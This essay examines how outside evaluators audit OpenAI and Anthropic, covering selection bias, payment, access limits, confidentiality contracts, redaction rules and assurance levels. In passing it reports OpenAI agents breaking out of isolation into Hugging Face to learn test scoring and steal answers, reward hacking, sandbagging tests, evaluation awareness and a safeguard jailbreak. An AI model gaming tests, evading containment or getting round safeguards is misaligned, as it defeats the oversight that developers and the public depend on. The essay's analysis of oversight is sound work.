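Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. That choice can bias a result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five firms would record 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 serious findings in the same systems, because they differ in skill and in what they count as serious. A developer that picks the firm that records the fewest gets a report with three serious findings, compared with an average of 6.2 across the five, and the report is accurate by that firm's standards. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how the firm's past reports compare with others'.

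A developer also has a reason to choose a demanding assessor, since praise from a group that nobody respects is worth little. In November, OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which fits this explanation better. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi called them good picks but criticised the terms they had to accept.

In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Some vetting is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. But the same power would let a company keep out a researcher known for finding embarrassing flaws, and outsiders wouldn't know unless the assessor could disclose the refusal.

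Business ties are a separate problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint group to help large businesses adopt Claude. Accenture therefore has an interest in Claude's reputation beyond the evaluation fee. Anthropic is paying that fee, and it conceded in its announcement that such work shouldn't be arranged this way, according to an earlier Next Web article linked in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" to evaluators' work. Anthropic announced the arrangement before the parties had settled its terms.

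Goodfire's case is less clear. It builds tools for studying how models work internally, and thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests that it values its independence, but it may become a takeover target again.

Assessors can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records, in its February 2026 entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". A public refusal at least stops readers from treating the assessor's involvement as approval.

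### Paying for the work

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in fees or subsidised use of its models, and some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that no payment depends on the results. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but assessors may still feel pressure to please the company if they want another contract.

Suppose an assessor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects the work to last four more years. If a harsh report makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to end the relationship, writing it costs the assessor an expected $800,000 in future fees. The developer can impose this cost even if it pays this year's fee in full regardless of what the report concludes.

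An assessor that takes no money still depends on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know, explicitly or implicitly, "that it comes at a cost". A group that has built its reputation on examining unreleased models has a lot to lose if developers stop inviting it.

In October, the companies considered barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. This would make the dependence worse, because an evaluator with a single client has no other work if the relationship breaks down. It also can't compare one company's practices with another's. Barring individuals would do less damage than barring whole organisations. METR had staff working inside Anthropic in October and an agreement with OpenAI in November, so no bar on organisations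 seems to have applied to it.

### Deciding what the assessor can see

OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors on 16 November. ITPro reported that OpenAI offers them "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The table lists the terms that OpenAI, the assessors and the press have described. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

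| Assessor | Question | Duration | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; interviews only with approved staff |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its own tests miss? | No length announced | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
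| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended? | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, documents and staff; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do the internal workings of models reveal during training? | No length announced | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will publish some findings |

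None of these is a security audit, although Apollo's and METR's work is relevant to whether OpenAI can contain its own agents. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor can have complete freedom within its scope and still never examine the question that most worries the public. METR, for example, sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of models' misbehaviour that METR proposed.

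Apollo Research had argued for much wider access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) noted that outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may also arise while a company uses a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, and testing the model itself won't reveal gaps in them.

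The pilot covers training, evaluations, internal use, and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An assessor can't hold a company to this promise without knowing the data exist.

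Limits on interviews make it harder for assessors to get information. OpenAI selects the employees who may speak to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders because "they tell you what you're missing."

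Like Anthropic, OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards for embedded evaluation, and it said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees or ask OpenAI for a statement about something they learned informally. A company has fair reasons to keep outsiders off Slack, where staff discuss customers, legal advice and one another. Even so, an employee with a complaint about a safeguard has to raise it with the evaluators in front of the employer.

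OpenAI employees have a further reason for caution, because the company recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may now tell assessors less. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, nobody had a good answer. He and his former colleagues are in dispute with the company, but their account of the negotiations matches the terms that emerged.

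By December, Apollo itself was complaining. EconoTimes quoted its head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could leave it unable to reach a definitive result. Transluce also said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. If Meinke is right, the pilot could at best partly answer the questions about training and would not answer those about internal use and detection.

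### The confidentiality agreement

Assessors sign a confidentiality agreement before they see anything. In November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its contracts for assessing models before release. The excerpts seem to come from at least two contract forms, since one calls the assessor the "Supplier" and another refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party".

Under the Supplier form, three groups of information are confidential:

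- what the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology and research while doing the work;
- the assessor's own work product, which would include its results and reports;
- the terms of the contract.

There are the usual exceptions for information that is already public, that the assessor already had, or that it lawfully got from somebody else.

The second item makes an assessor's results OpenAI's confidential information as soon as they exist, even if they reveal nothing about how OpenAI built the model. The third item prevents the assessor from telling readers what rules it worked under, so a reader of its report might not know that OpenAI had to approve the text. OpenAI partly fixed this by publishing the excerpts.

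The same form then lets the assessor use its work for research, academic publication and education if the use is not commercial, discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and has passed OpenAI's "review and approval in writing". All three conditions must be met, so a paper that contains no confidential information still needs OpenAI's approval.

The published wording doesn't list grounds for refusing approval or set a deadline for giving it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cites reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that came out after such reviews. These reports show that OpenAI approves some publications, but not whether it has blocked others. Nothing in the excerpt would stop it from refusing a paper because it disliked the conclusion.

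OpenAI treats a model's outputs as confidential if it hasn't released that version to the public by the assessor's proposed publication date. Suppose an assessor tests an early checkpoint in March, with some safeguards removed, and OpenAI releases the finished model in June. The March results stay confidential because OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoint itself. Yet such versions are often the most informative to test. OpenAI gave its cybersecurity and biosafety assessors models both with and without safeguards so they could measure the underlying capabilities.

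Under the other contract form, confidentiality lapses two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Suppose that on 1 March 2026 OpenAI tells an assessor that a monitoring system was off for a week, and also explains how it trains a model to reason. The assessor could reveal the monitoring failure on 1 March 2028, but might never be free to reveal the training method. Two years is also a long wait in this industry, since most readers would be using newer models by then.

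This second form gives researchers more freedom to publish work on released models. They do not need written approval to publish non-commercial results from a publicly available version. An assessor may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

OpenAI described a similar division in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Evaluators who tested a released model independently could publish without permission. Outside red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, needed prior approval to publish results from tests before release. OpenAI and the evaluator agreed on excerpts or wording for the system card, but OpenAI had "the final say".

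### Drafting and company review

A developer can help correct a draft report before publication. An assessor who has spent a few weeks with an unfamiliar system will misunderstand some of it, and the engineers who built the system can spot the errors. To ensure accuracy, the developer needs a right to comment on the text but not a right to approve it. If the assessor rejects a correction, the developer can publish its objection alongside the report.

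The negotiations after the September promises were about this difference. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals, and one proposal was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

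Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

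Anthropic's distinction is understandable, because a new firm is more likely to make mistakes or reveal something by accident. But a new firm is also the least able to resist an unjustified change, and readers have no earlier reports to judge it by. It is unclear from the public statements whether Anthropic classes Faculty as new. If it does, its first embedded evaluator would have less editorial freedom than Amodei's statement suggested.

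OpenAI's answer describes a narrower power than the one in its 2025 Supplier contract, which required written approval for the whole publication. That would be an improvement for assessors if new contracts follow it. A contract that Reuters saw barred evaluators only from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. What assessors can publish under such a term depends on what counts as confidential, and the 2025 definition covered everything the assessor produced.

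The September promises and the October demands don't flatly contradict each other, because Amodei spoke of "key findings", which leaves room for a company to control the rest. For example, an assessor might conclude that a monitoring system is inadequate because it missed 40 of 100 simulated attacks. The company could remove the numbers without editing the key finding. Readers would still learn that the assessor was dissatisfied, but they couldn't judge whether they agreed.

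### Redaction and publication

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed published terms on what OpenAI may remove from an assessor's reports. thezvi quotes them from Apollo's announcement. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

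A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor often fails, Apollo has to find the failures in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm them. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumors, but they may also never learn of a true account that left no written trace.

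In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. The 2025 Supplier form did the opposite by making the contract's own terms confidential. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least be able to tell whether the assessor looked and found no problem or was unable to look.

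METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to take part in a pilot review of OpenAI's agent monitoring, whose findings appeared in October. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. The two groups agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the public summary. The Straits Times reported that they could not independently disclose the redactions, unlike in some earlier evaluations. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

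The pilot predates the September promises, so it doesn't show that OpenAI broke them. But the summary came out nine days after OpenAI said that disclosing major redactions was its standard practice. Readers therefore need to know the terms of each report and can't rely on a company's description of its usual practice.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case is the investigation that METR and Redwood carried out after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher examined how the agents had behaved and worked together. OpenAI first planned to have them on site for two days. Reuters reported that the work took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had accepted the original schedule, they would have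 based their report on less complete transcripts.

According to their August report, about 700 agents were involved, out of roughly 1,200 that the test was supposed to keep isolated from one another. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers.

To get through all the material in six days, the three researchers would have had to read about eight messages or files a minute, even if all of them had attended every visit and read for eight hours a day. Mother Jones reported that they instead "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as much worse than those of human researchers. One of the team, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' outputs "were often missing key details, wrong, overconfident,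 or really hard to understand". The conclusion about motive deserves less confidence than simple facts, such as how many agents took part, because it is harder to check against the records.

Before publication, OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Their account is useful because they saw both versions, but it is still their own judgement, and readers can't check it against the drafts. Changes of emphasis are particularly hard to assess from outside, because a report can keep every fact and still alarm people less if its most serious finding moves from the first page to the tenth.

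More worryingly, the researchers also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They wanted outside investigations to continue, at OpenAI and elsewhere, and knew that other developers would see how this one turned out, so OpenAI didn't need to threaten them. Their concern was for the public benefit of future investigations, but it pushed them in the same direction as a commercial assessor's hope of another contract.

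### Three rules for redaction

How much a reader can infer from a published report depends on who decides what to cut and whether the report shows where cuts were made. Suppose assessors complete 100 audits, and 30 of their reports contain a serious finding. Before publication, the companies remove the finding from 18 of these. They also cut harmless confidential details from 14 of the other 70 reports. The published reports then include 12 with a serious finding and 88 without one.

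**Under a company veto**, the company can cut anything from a report without disclosing the cut. Of the 88 reports that look clean, 18, or about 20 per cent, omit a serious finding. The reader already knew that 30 per cent of all audits found something serious, so a drop to 20 per cent is only mildly reassuring. If the companies removed all 30 findings, every report would look clean and the reader would learn nothing from one. OpenAI's 2025 Supplier contract allowed this, and also allowed the company to stop publication altogether. The monitoring pilot came close to such a veto, since the assessors couldn't disclose the cuts on their own.

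**If companies may cut only for listed reasons and must mark each cut**, readers learn much more, even if companies make the same cuts. Of the 88 reports with no visible serious finding, 56 have no marks, so readers who trust the assessor can conclude that those audits found nothing serious. The other 32 have marks, and in 18 of them the company cut a serious finding. Companies also have a reason to cut less, because each mark makes readers suspicious. The stated reasons help readers interpret the marks.

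Apollo's terms are close to this rule, but the company still decides whether a passage is confidential, and it may stretch the definition. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions partly guards against this, because Apollo has seen the missing passage and can tell readers whether it matters.

A neutral third party could instead read the full report and rule on each proposed cut, much as judges privately inspect disputed documents before deciding whether the other side may see them. Suppose the third party finds a valid security reason for removing only six of the 18 serious findings, restores the other 12, and approves all 14 harmless cuts. Twenty reports would then have marks but no visible serious finding, and six of those 20, or 30 per cent, would hide a serious finding. Serious findings occur at the same rate among all 100 audits, so a mark would no longer be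 a reason to suspect the company.

| Rule | Chance that a report with no visible serious finding hides one | Whom readers must trust about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Company veto, cuts unmarked | 20% | The company |
| Listed reasons, cuts marked | 0% without marks; 56% with marks | The company's use of the reasons, checked by the assessor's comments |
| Neutral third party, cuts marked | 0% without marks; 30% with marks | The third party |

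Different invented numbers would change the percentages, but marking cuts would still have an advantage. It also has little downside, since it reveals only that something is missing. A neutral decision-maker is harder to arrange, because that person would need to understand both security and AI and would become another target for intruders. If the developer chose and paid that person, the problems of selection and payment would return. The published terms of OpenAI's four agreements don't provide for such a person.

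All three rules cover only text the assessor has written, so they can't reveal a criticism the assessor left out of the draft for fear of losing access. METR and Redwood's admission suggests this can happen. Protection against it would have to be in place before the assessor starts writing, for example through a multi-year contract that the developer can't end because of an unfavourable report.

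## What a report must contain to tell readers anything

A report is informative only if the auditor would have written something different had the developer's security been worse. Even an auditor with full control over the text can publish an uninformative report. For example, the statement that a developer "maintains a comprehensive security programme" may well be true, but an auditor could also write it about a developer whose model weights were easy to steal.

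### How much a clean report should reassure readers

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses this test in numbers. If 300 of 1,000 developers have a serious weakness, then before any audit a reader should give each developer a 30 per cent chance of having one.

A thorough audit catches 90 per cent of serious weaknesses and wrongly reports one at 10 per cent of sound developers. It therefore gives clean reports to 30 of the 300 weak developers and 630 of the 700 sound ones. Of the 660 developers with clean reports, 30 are weak, so a developer with a clean report has about a 4.5 per cent chance of having a serious weakness, compared with 30 per cent for developers overall.

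A superficial audit catches only 20 per cent of serious weaknesses and raises false alarms at 5 per cent of the sound developers, so 240 weak developers and 665 sound ones receive clean reports. These reports may use exactly the same words as the other auditor's, but the chance of a serious weakness after one of them is 240 in 905, or about 26.5 per cent, only slightly lower than the 30 per cent before the audit.

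In general, let p be the chance of a serious weakness before the audit, d the share of weaknesses that the audit catches, and f the rate of false alarms. The chance after a clean report is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If d equals f, weak and sound developers get clean reports equally often, so the formula returns p and readers learn nothing from the audit.

An auditor can roughly estimate its catch rate if somebody repeats its work, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way to check the quality of audits. Suppose, for illustration, that a second team working separately finds six serious weaknesses, four of which the first team had already reported. The first team's catch rate is then roughly two-thirds. That estimate is probably too high, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find is often hard for the other.

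Unfavourable results are easier to interpret. If the thorough audit finds a problem, the chance of a serious weakness is about 79 per cent, and if the superficial audit finds one, the chance is still about 63 per cent. An auditor who copies the weights has shown that a weakness exists, even if the report contains little else. Readers therefore need the details of an audit mostly when its conclusion is favourable.

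### Publishing only the good result

Now suppose each developer commissions three thorough audits from different firms and publishes only a clean one. A weak developer has a 10 per cent chance of passing each audit, so its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. About 81 of the 300 weak developers will have a clean report to publish, as will 699 of the 700 sound ones. About 10 per cent of the developers with a published clean report will therefore be weak, but a reader who doesn't know about the other two audits will think the figure is 4.5 per cent. With ten audits to choose from, the true figure would be about 22 per cent.

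This calculation assumes that the firms' mistakes are independent. If all three rely on the same incomplete list of servers, they will tend to miss the same weakness. Shopping around then helps a weak developer less, but three clean reports also provide little more evidence of security than one.

The remedy is for the developer or the assessor to register each audit publicly before anyone knows the result. In the example, readers would then see three registered audits and one clean report. If they assume that the missing reports were bad, they should put the chance of a serious weakness at about 79 per cent, so the developer would gain nothing by hiding the two bad results.

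A developer can have an honest reason for a series of audits, since the first may find a weakness that engineers repair before the next. The latest report is then the best guide to the developer's current security, as long as readers know about the earlier ones.

A register can also record how the auditor plans to do the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors specify their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results, as scientists often do. Otherwise an auditor who finds a problem can decide that it was outside the audit's questions.

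### Ten things to look for

To use a favourable report, readers need to estimate how likely the audit was to catch a weakness and know whether anyone selected or softened the result. The table lists ten features of a report that help readers do this, with example sentences from an imaginary audit of how a developer stores its model weights.

| Feature | Informative sentence | Empty sentence |
|---|---|---|
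| Criteria fixed beforehand | "We agreed before starting that any way for one person to copy the weights alone would be a serious finding." | "We assessed the company against best practice." |
| Scope and exclusions | "We examined all 40 company systems that store weights, but not the two data centres run by a supplier." | "The audit covered key systems." |
| Access and time | "Four of us worked on site for nine weeks and read the access logs directly." | "The company gave us extensive access." |
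| Method and sampling | "We checked 100 copies of the weights, drawn at random from a log of 6,200." | "We reviewed a representative sample." |
| Findings with severity | "We recorded three serious findings. In the worst, six systems let one employee copy the weights alone." | "We identified opportunities for improvement." |
| Opinion and confidence | "The controls would not stop a dishonest employee. We have high confidence in this conclusion." | "The company takes security very seriously." |
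| What the assessor couldn't check | "We could not confirm that the list of 40 systems was complete." | "Our work had the usual limitations." |
| Marked redactions | "The company removed two passages for security reasons. Neither changes our opinion." | "We have omitted sensitive details." |
| Conflicts of interest | "The company paid us $900,000, which is 18 per cent of our revenue this year." | "We are an independent firm." |
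| Registration | "We registered this audit on 2 March, before we began, and we have listed the company's two other audits this year." | "The company regularly commissions audits." |

**Criteria** matter because an auditor who chooses them late can fit them to the result. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. In June the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a long set of procedures, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). Auditors who follow it check, for example, that a company's independent audits cover both the environments where it trains models and the infrastructure that serves customers.

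If a report doesn't state its **scope** clearly, readers may apply an accurate conclusion about one part of a company to the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may defend its public service well but leave its weights or research records exposed. An auditor may approve the flagship product while an internal model has weaker controls and broader permissions.

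The **time** assessors get varies a lot. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the conditions for outside tests of models before release, relying largely on the companies' own answers. The longest continuous access any evaluator had was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. But two weeks with the source code may be worth more than five with a customer's account, so a report should describe the kind of access as well as its length.

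**Sampling** can determine whether an audit is thorough or superficial. Suppose staff copied the model weights thousands of times and 3 per cent of the copies lacked the required second approval. An auditor who checks 25 copies at random has a 47 per cent chance of finding no violation. With 100 copies, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Even a large sample will miss suspicious copies if the company leaves them out of the log. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of model development to start from a complete inventory of models and check it against separate records, such as training job logs.

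A list of **findings** is easier to interpret if the assessor has rated their severity. In an example from outside the frontier developers, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents: two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. Readers also learned which software versions contained the fixes. Severity ratings are less useful when the audited company assigns them. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers at Google DeepMind chose their own methods, but the company's experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports.

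Severity also affects when an auditor can publish a finding. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from the more common "behavioral flaws" in models. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability if attackers could exploit it to do concrete harm in the near term and a feasible technical fix exists. Transluce's policy is to warn the developer about security vulnerabilities before publishing them.

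The **opinion** saves readers from guessing whether three serious findings are normal or alarming. It needs a confidence level, because an auditor may have good evidence about some controls but rely mostly on the company's word for others.

Assessors should also list what they couldn't check. METR promised that its report on Anthropic would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditing standards already allow in finance. Without that rule, a company could get a better report by hiding a bad system.

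Readers can interpret **redactions** only if they know the assessor's publication rights, which vary even within one company. NDTV described three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. In October, SecureBio was in the lowest tier and METR in the highest, so a reassuring statement from METR would be stronger evidence than the same statement from SecureBio.

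An assessor that has read the confidential text can also warn readers when the public version misleads them. METR compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to Boston 25 News's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

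Statements about **conflicts of interest** should cover money, shares and anything else the assessor depends on. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Boston 25 News noted that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, including for research and engineering. According to Brundage and colleagues, a client in other industries that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's annual fees typically threatens the auditor's independence. They think AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

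### RAND's security levels as criteria

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker that a developer could probably prevent from stealing its model weights. Readers can't learn from a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate which attackers a company could stop.

| Level | Attacker that the defences would probably stop |
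|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

RAND designed SL3 to withstand an attack by about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. A developer that meets SL3 could therefore still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service.

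An opinion such as "the weight store meets SL3 but not SL4" would have been different if security had been worse, and it doesn't reveal where the weaknesses are. Publishing it might encourage a state to attack, although a capable intelligence service can probably make its own estimate of the developer's security.

The levels have two drawbacks as audit criteria. An auditor can't observe directly whether a system would stop a powerful state, so it has to rely on required measures and test attacks. If a small commercial team tries to break in and fails, that is only weak evidence that the system meets SL4. The levels also cover only the theft of weights. A developer could protect its weights from spies and still let one of its own agents escape from a sandbox, so an audit of containment would need other criteria.

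### AI Assurance Levels

RAND's security levels (SLs) measure how strong a developer's defences are, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. An auditor could be very confident that a developer's security is very poor. A complete opinion would give both levels, for example "SL3, at AAL-2".

| Level | Time and access | What a reader could conclude from a favourable report | What the audit could still miss |
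|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | Standard tests of that system found no glaring problem | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; logs, internal records, and interviews across departments | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
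| AAL-3, high | Several years; any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Conclusions about the whole company are very likely true | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company's claims hold even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

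At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, it bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests. The payment rules also become stricter, and at AAL-3 the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

This means a single catch rate, like the one in the Bayesian example, is too simple. An AAL-1 auditor might find most of an honest company's mistakes but almost nothing that a dishonest company had hidden. A clean AAL-1 report should therefore barely reduce a reader's suspicion that a developer is concealing something.

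Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. When they wrote, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached, AAL-3 looked very difficult, and AAL-4 looked infeasible. The higher levels depend partly on methods that researchers are still developing, such as reliable accounting of how a company uses all its computing power.

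The public would receive a standardised summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The company could write the summary if the auditor attested that it was fair. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions. Each conclusion would come with the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version and safety configuration, and would lapse when those conditions changed. A public tracker could show each company's policies, lead auditor and latest conclusions.

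A summary that an auditor has confirmed is fair is better than a company's unchecked one, but it doesn't replace the details in the list of ten. If it gives only a scope, a level and a conclusion, readers can't tell how large the samples were. Companies will also probably often fix problems before the results are published. Unless the summary mentions those fixes, a developer that passed at once and one that had to fix 20 serious weaknesses could have identical summaries.

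### OpenAI's advice on testing models

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published on 29 May 2026, gives guidance on some of these points. It covers tests of models and their safeguards rather than audits of a company's defences, but in both cases a failed attack is informative only if the attack was serious.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should first state which claim they are testing, such as what a model can do at its best, whether its safeguards withstand attack, or how it compares with another model. Each claim needs a different harness, meaning the tools, memory, instructions and retry rules used with the model during a test. Evaluators should keep conditions the same when comparing two models, and use the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably build when measuring what one model can do.

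The number of tokens (pieces of text) a model is allowed to process during a test can also change the result. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. A report on the smaller test alone could have made the model look much safer than it was. OpenAI recommends calling a result a lower bound if performance is still rising at the highest limit tested.

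The results of safeguard tests also depend on how hard the testers try and what methods they use. The institute's experts found a way past the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then built a harness that automatically reused the method and succeeded across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A test limited to simple prompts could have supported only a much narrower claim. For the same reason, a report on a penetration test should state how many people attacked the company, for how long and with what tools.

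OpenAI also lists ways in which a score can mislead even when the harness is right:

- **Reward hacking:** the model gets credit through a shortcut. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out the successes that came from shortcuts, the estimate fell to about six hours.
- **Refusals:** the model declines a task that it could have done.
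- **Contamination:** the model saw the answers in training or finds them online during the test.
- **Broken problems:** the task has a wrong answer key, a missing file or an unfair scoring rule.
- **Sandbagging:** the model deliberately does badly because a high score would have consequences it wants to avoid.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by suggesting to it that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or train away its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control samples. A model that recognises a test may behave well whether or not it can be trusted, so the correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Readers would not know this if Apollo had reported only the answers.

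OpenAI wants reports to describe the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, how the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading scores. This is good advice about method, and some of it would make OpenAI's own models look more dangerous. But the list leaves out who paid the evaluator, who could edit the text, and whether other evaluations went unpublished, so an evaluator could follow all of the advice and publish only the one favourable test out of three. Details are also "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so the developer can withhold information readers need.

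### One outside review against the list

The pilot review of OpenAI's agent monitoring by METR and Redwood Research is a useful test of the list because the two groups examined a safeguard from the inside and published a summary on 22 October 2026. The scores below are based on the account in The Straits Times, which may omit details, so the summary may deserve higher scores where the table has "not reported".

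| Feature | What readers learned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Not reported | 0 |
| Scope and exclusions | The monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July, without later additions | 1 |
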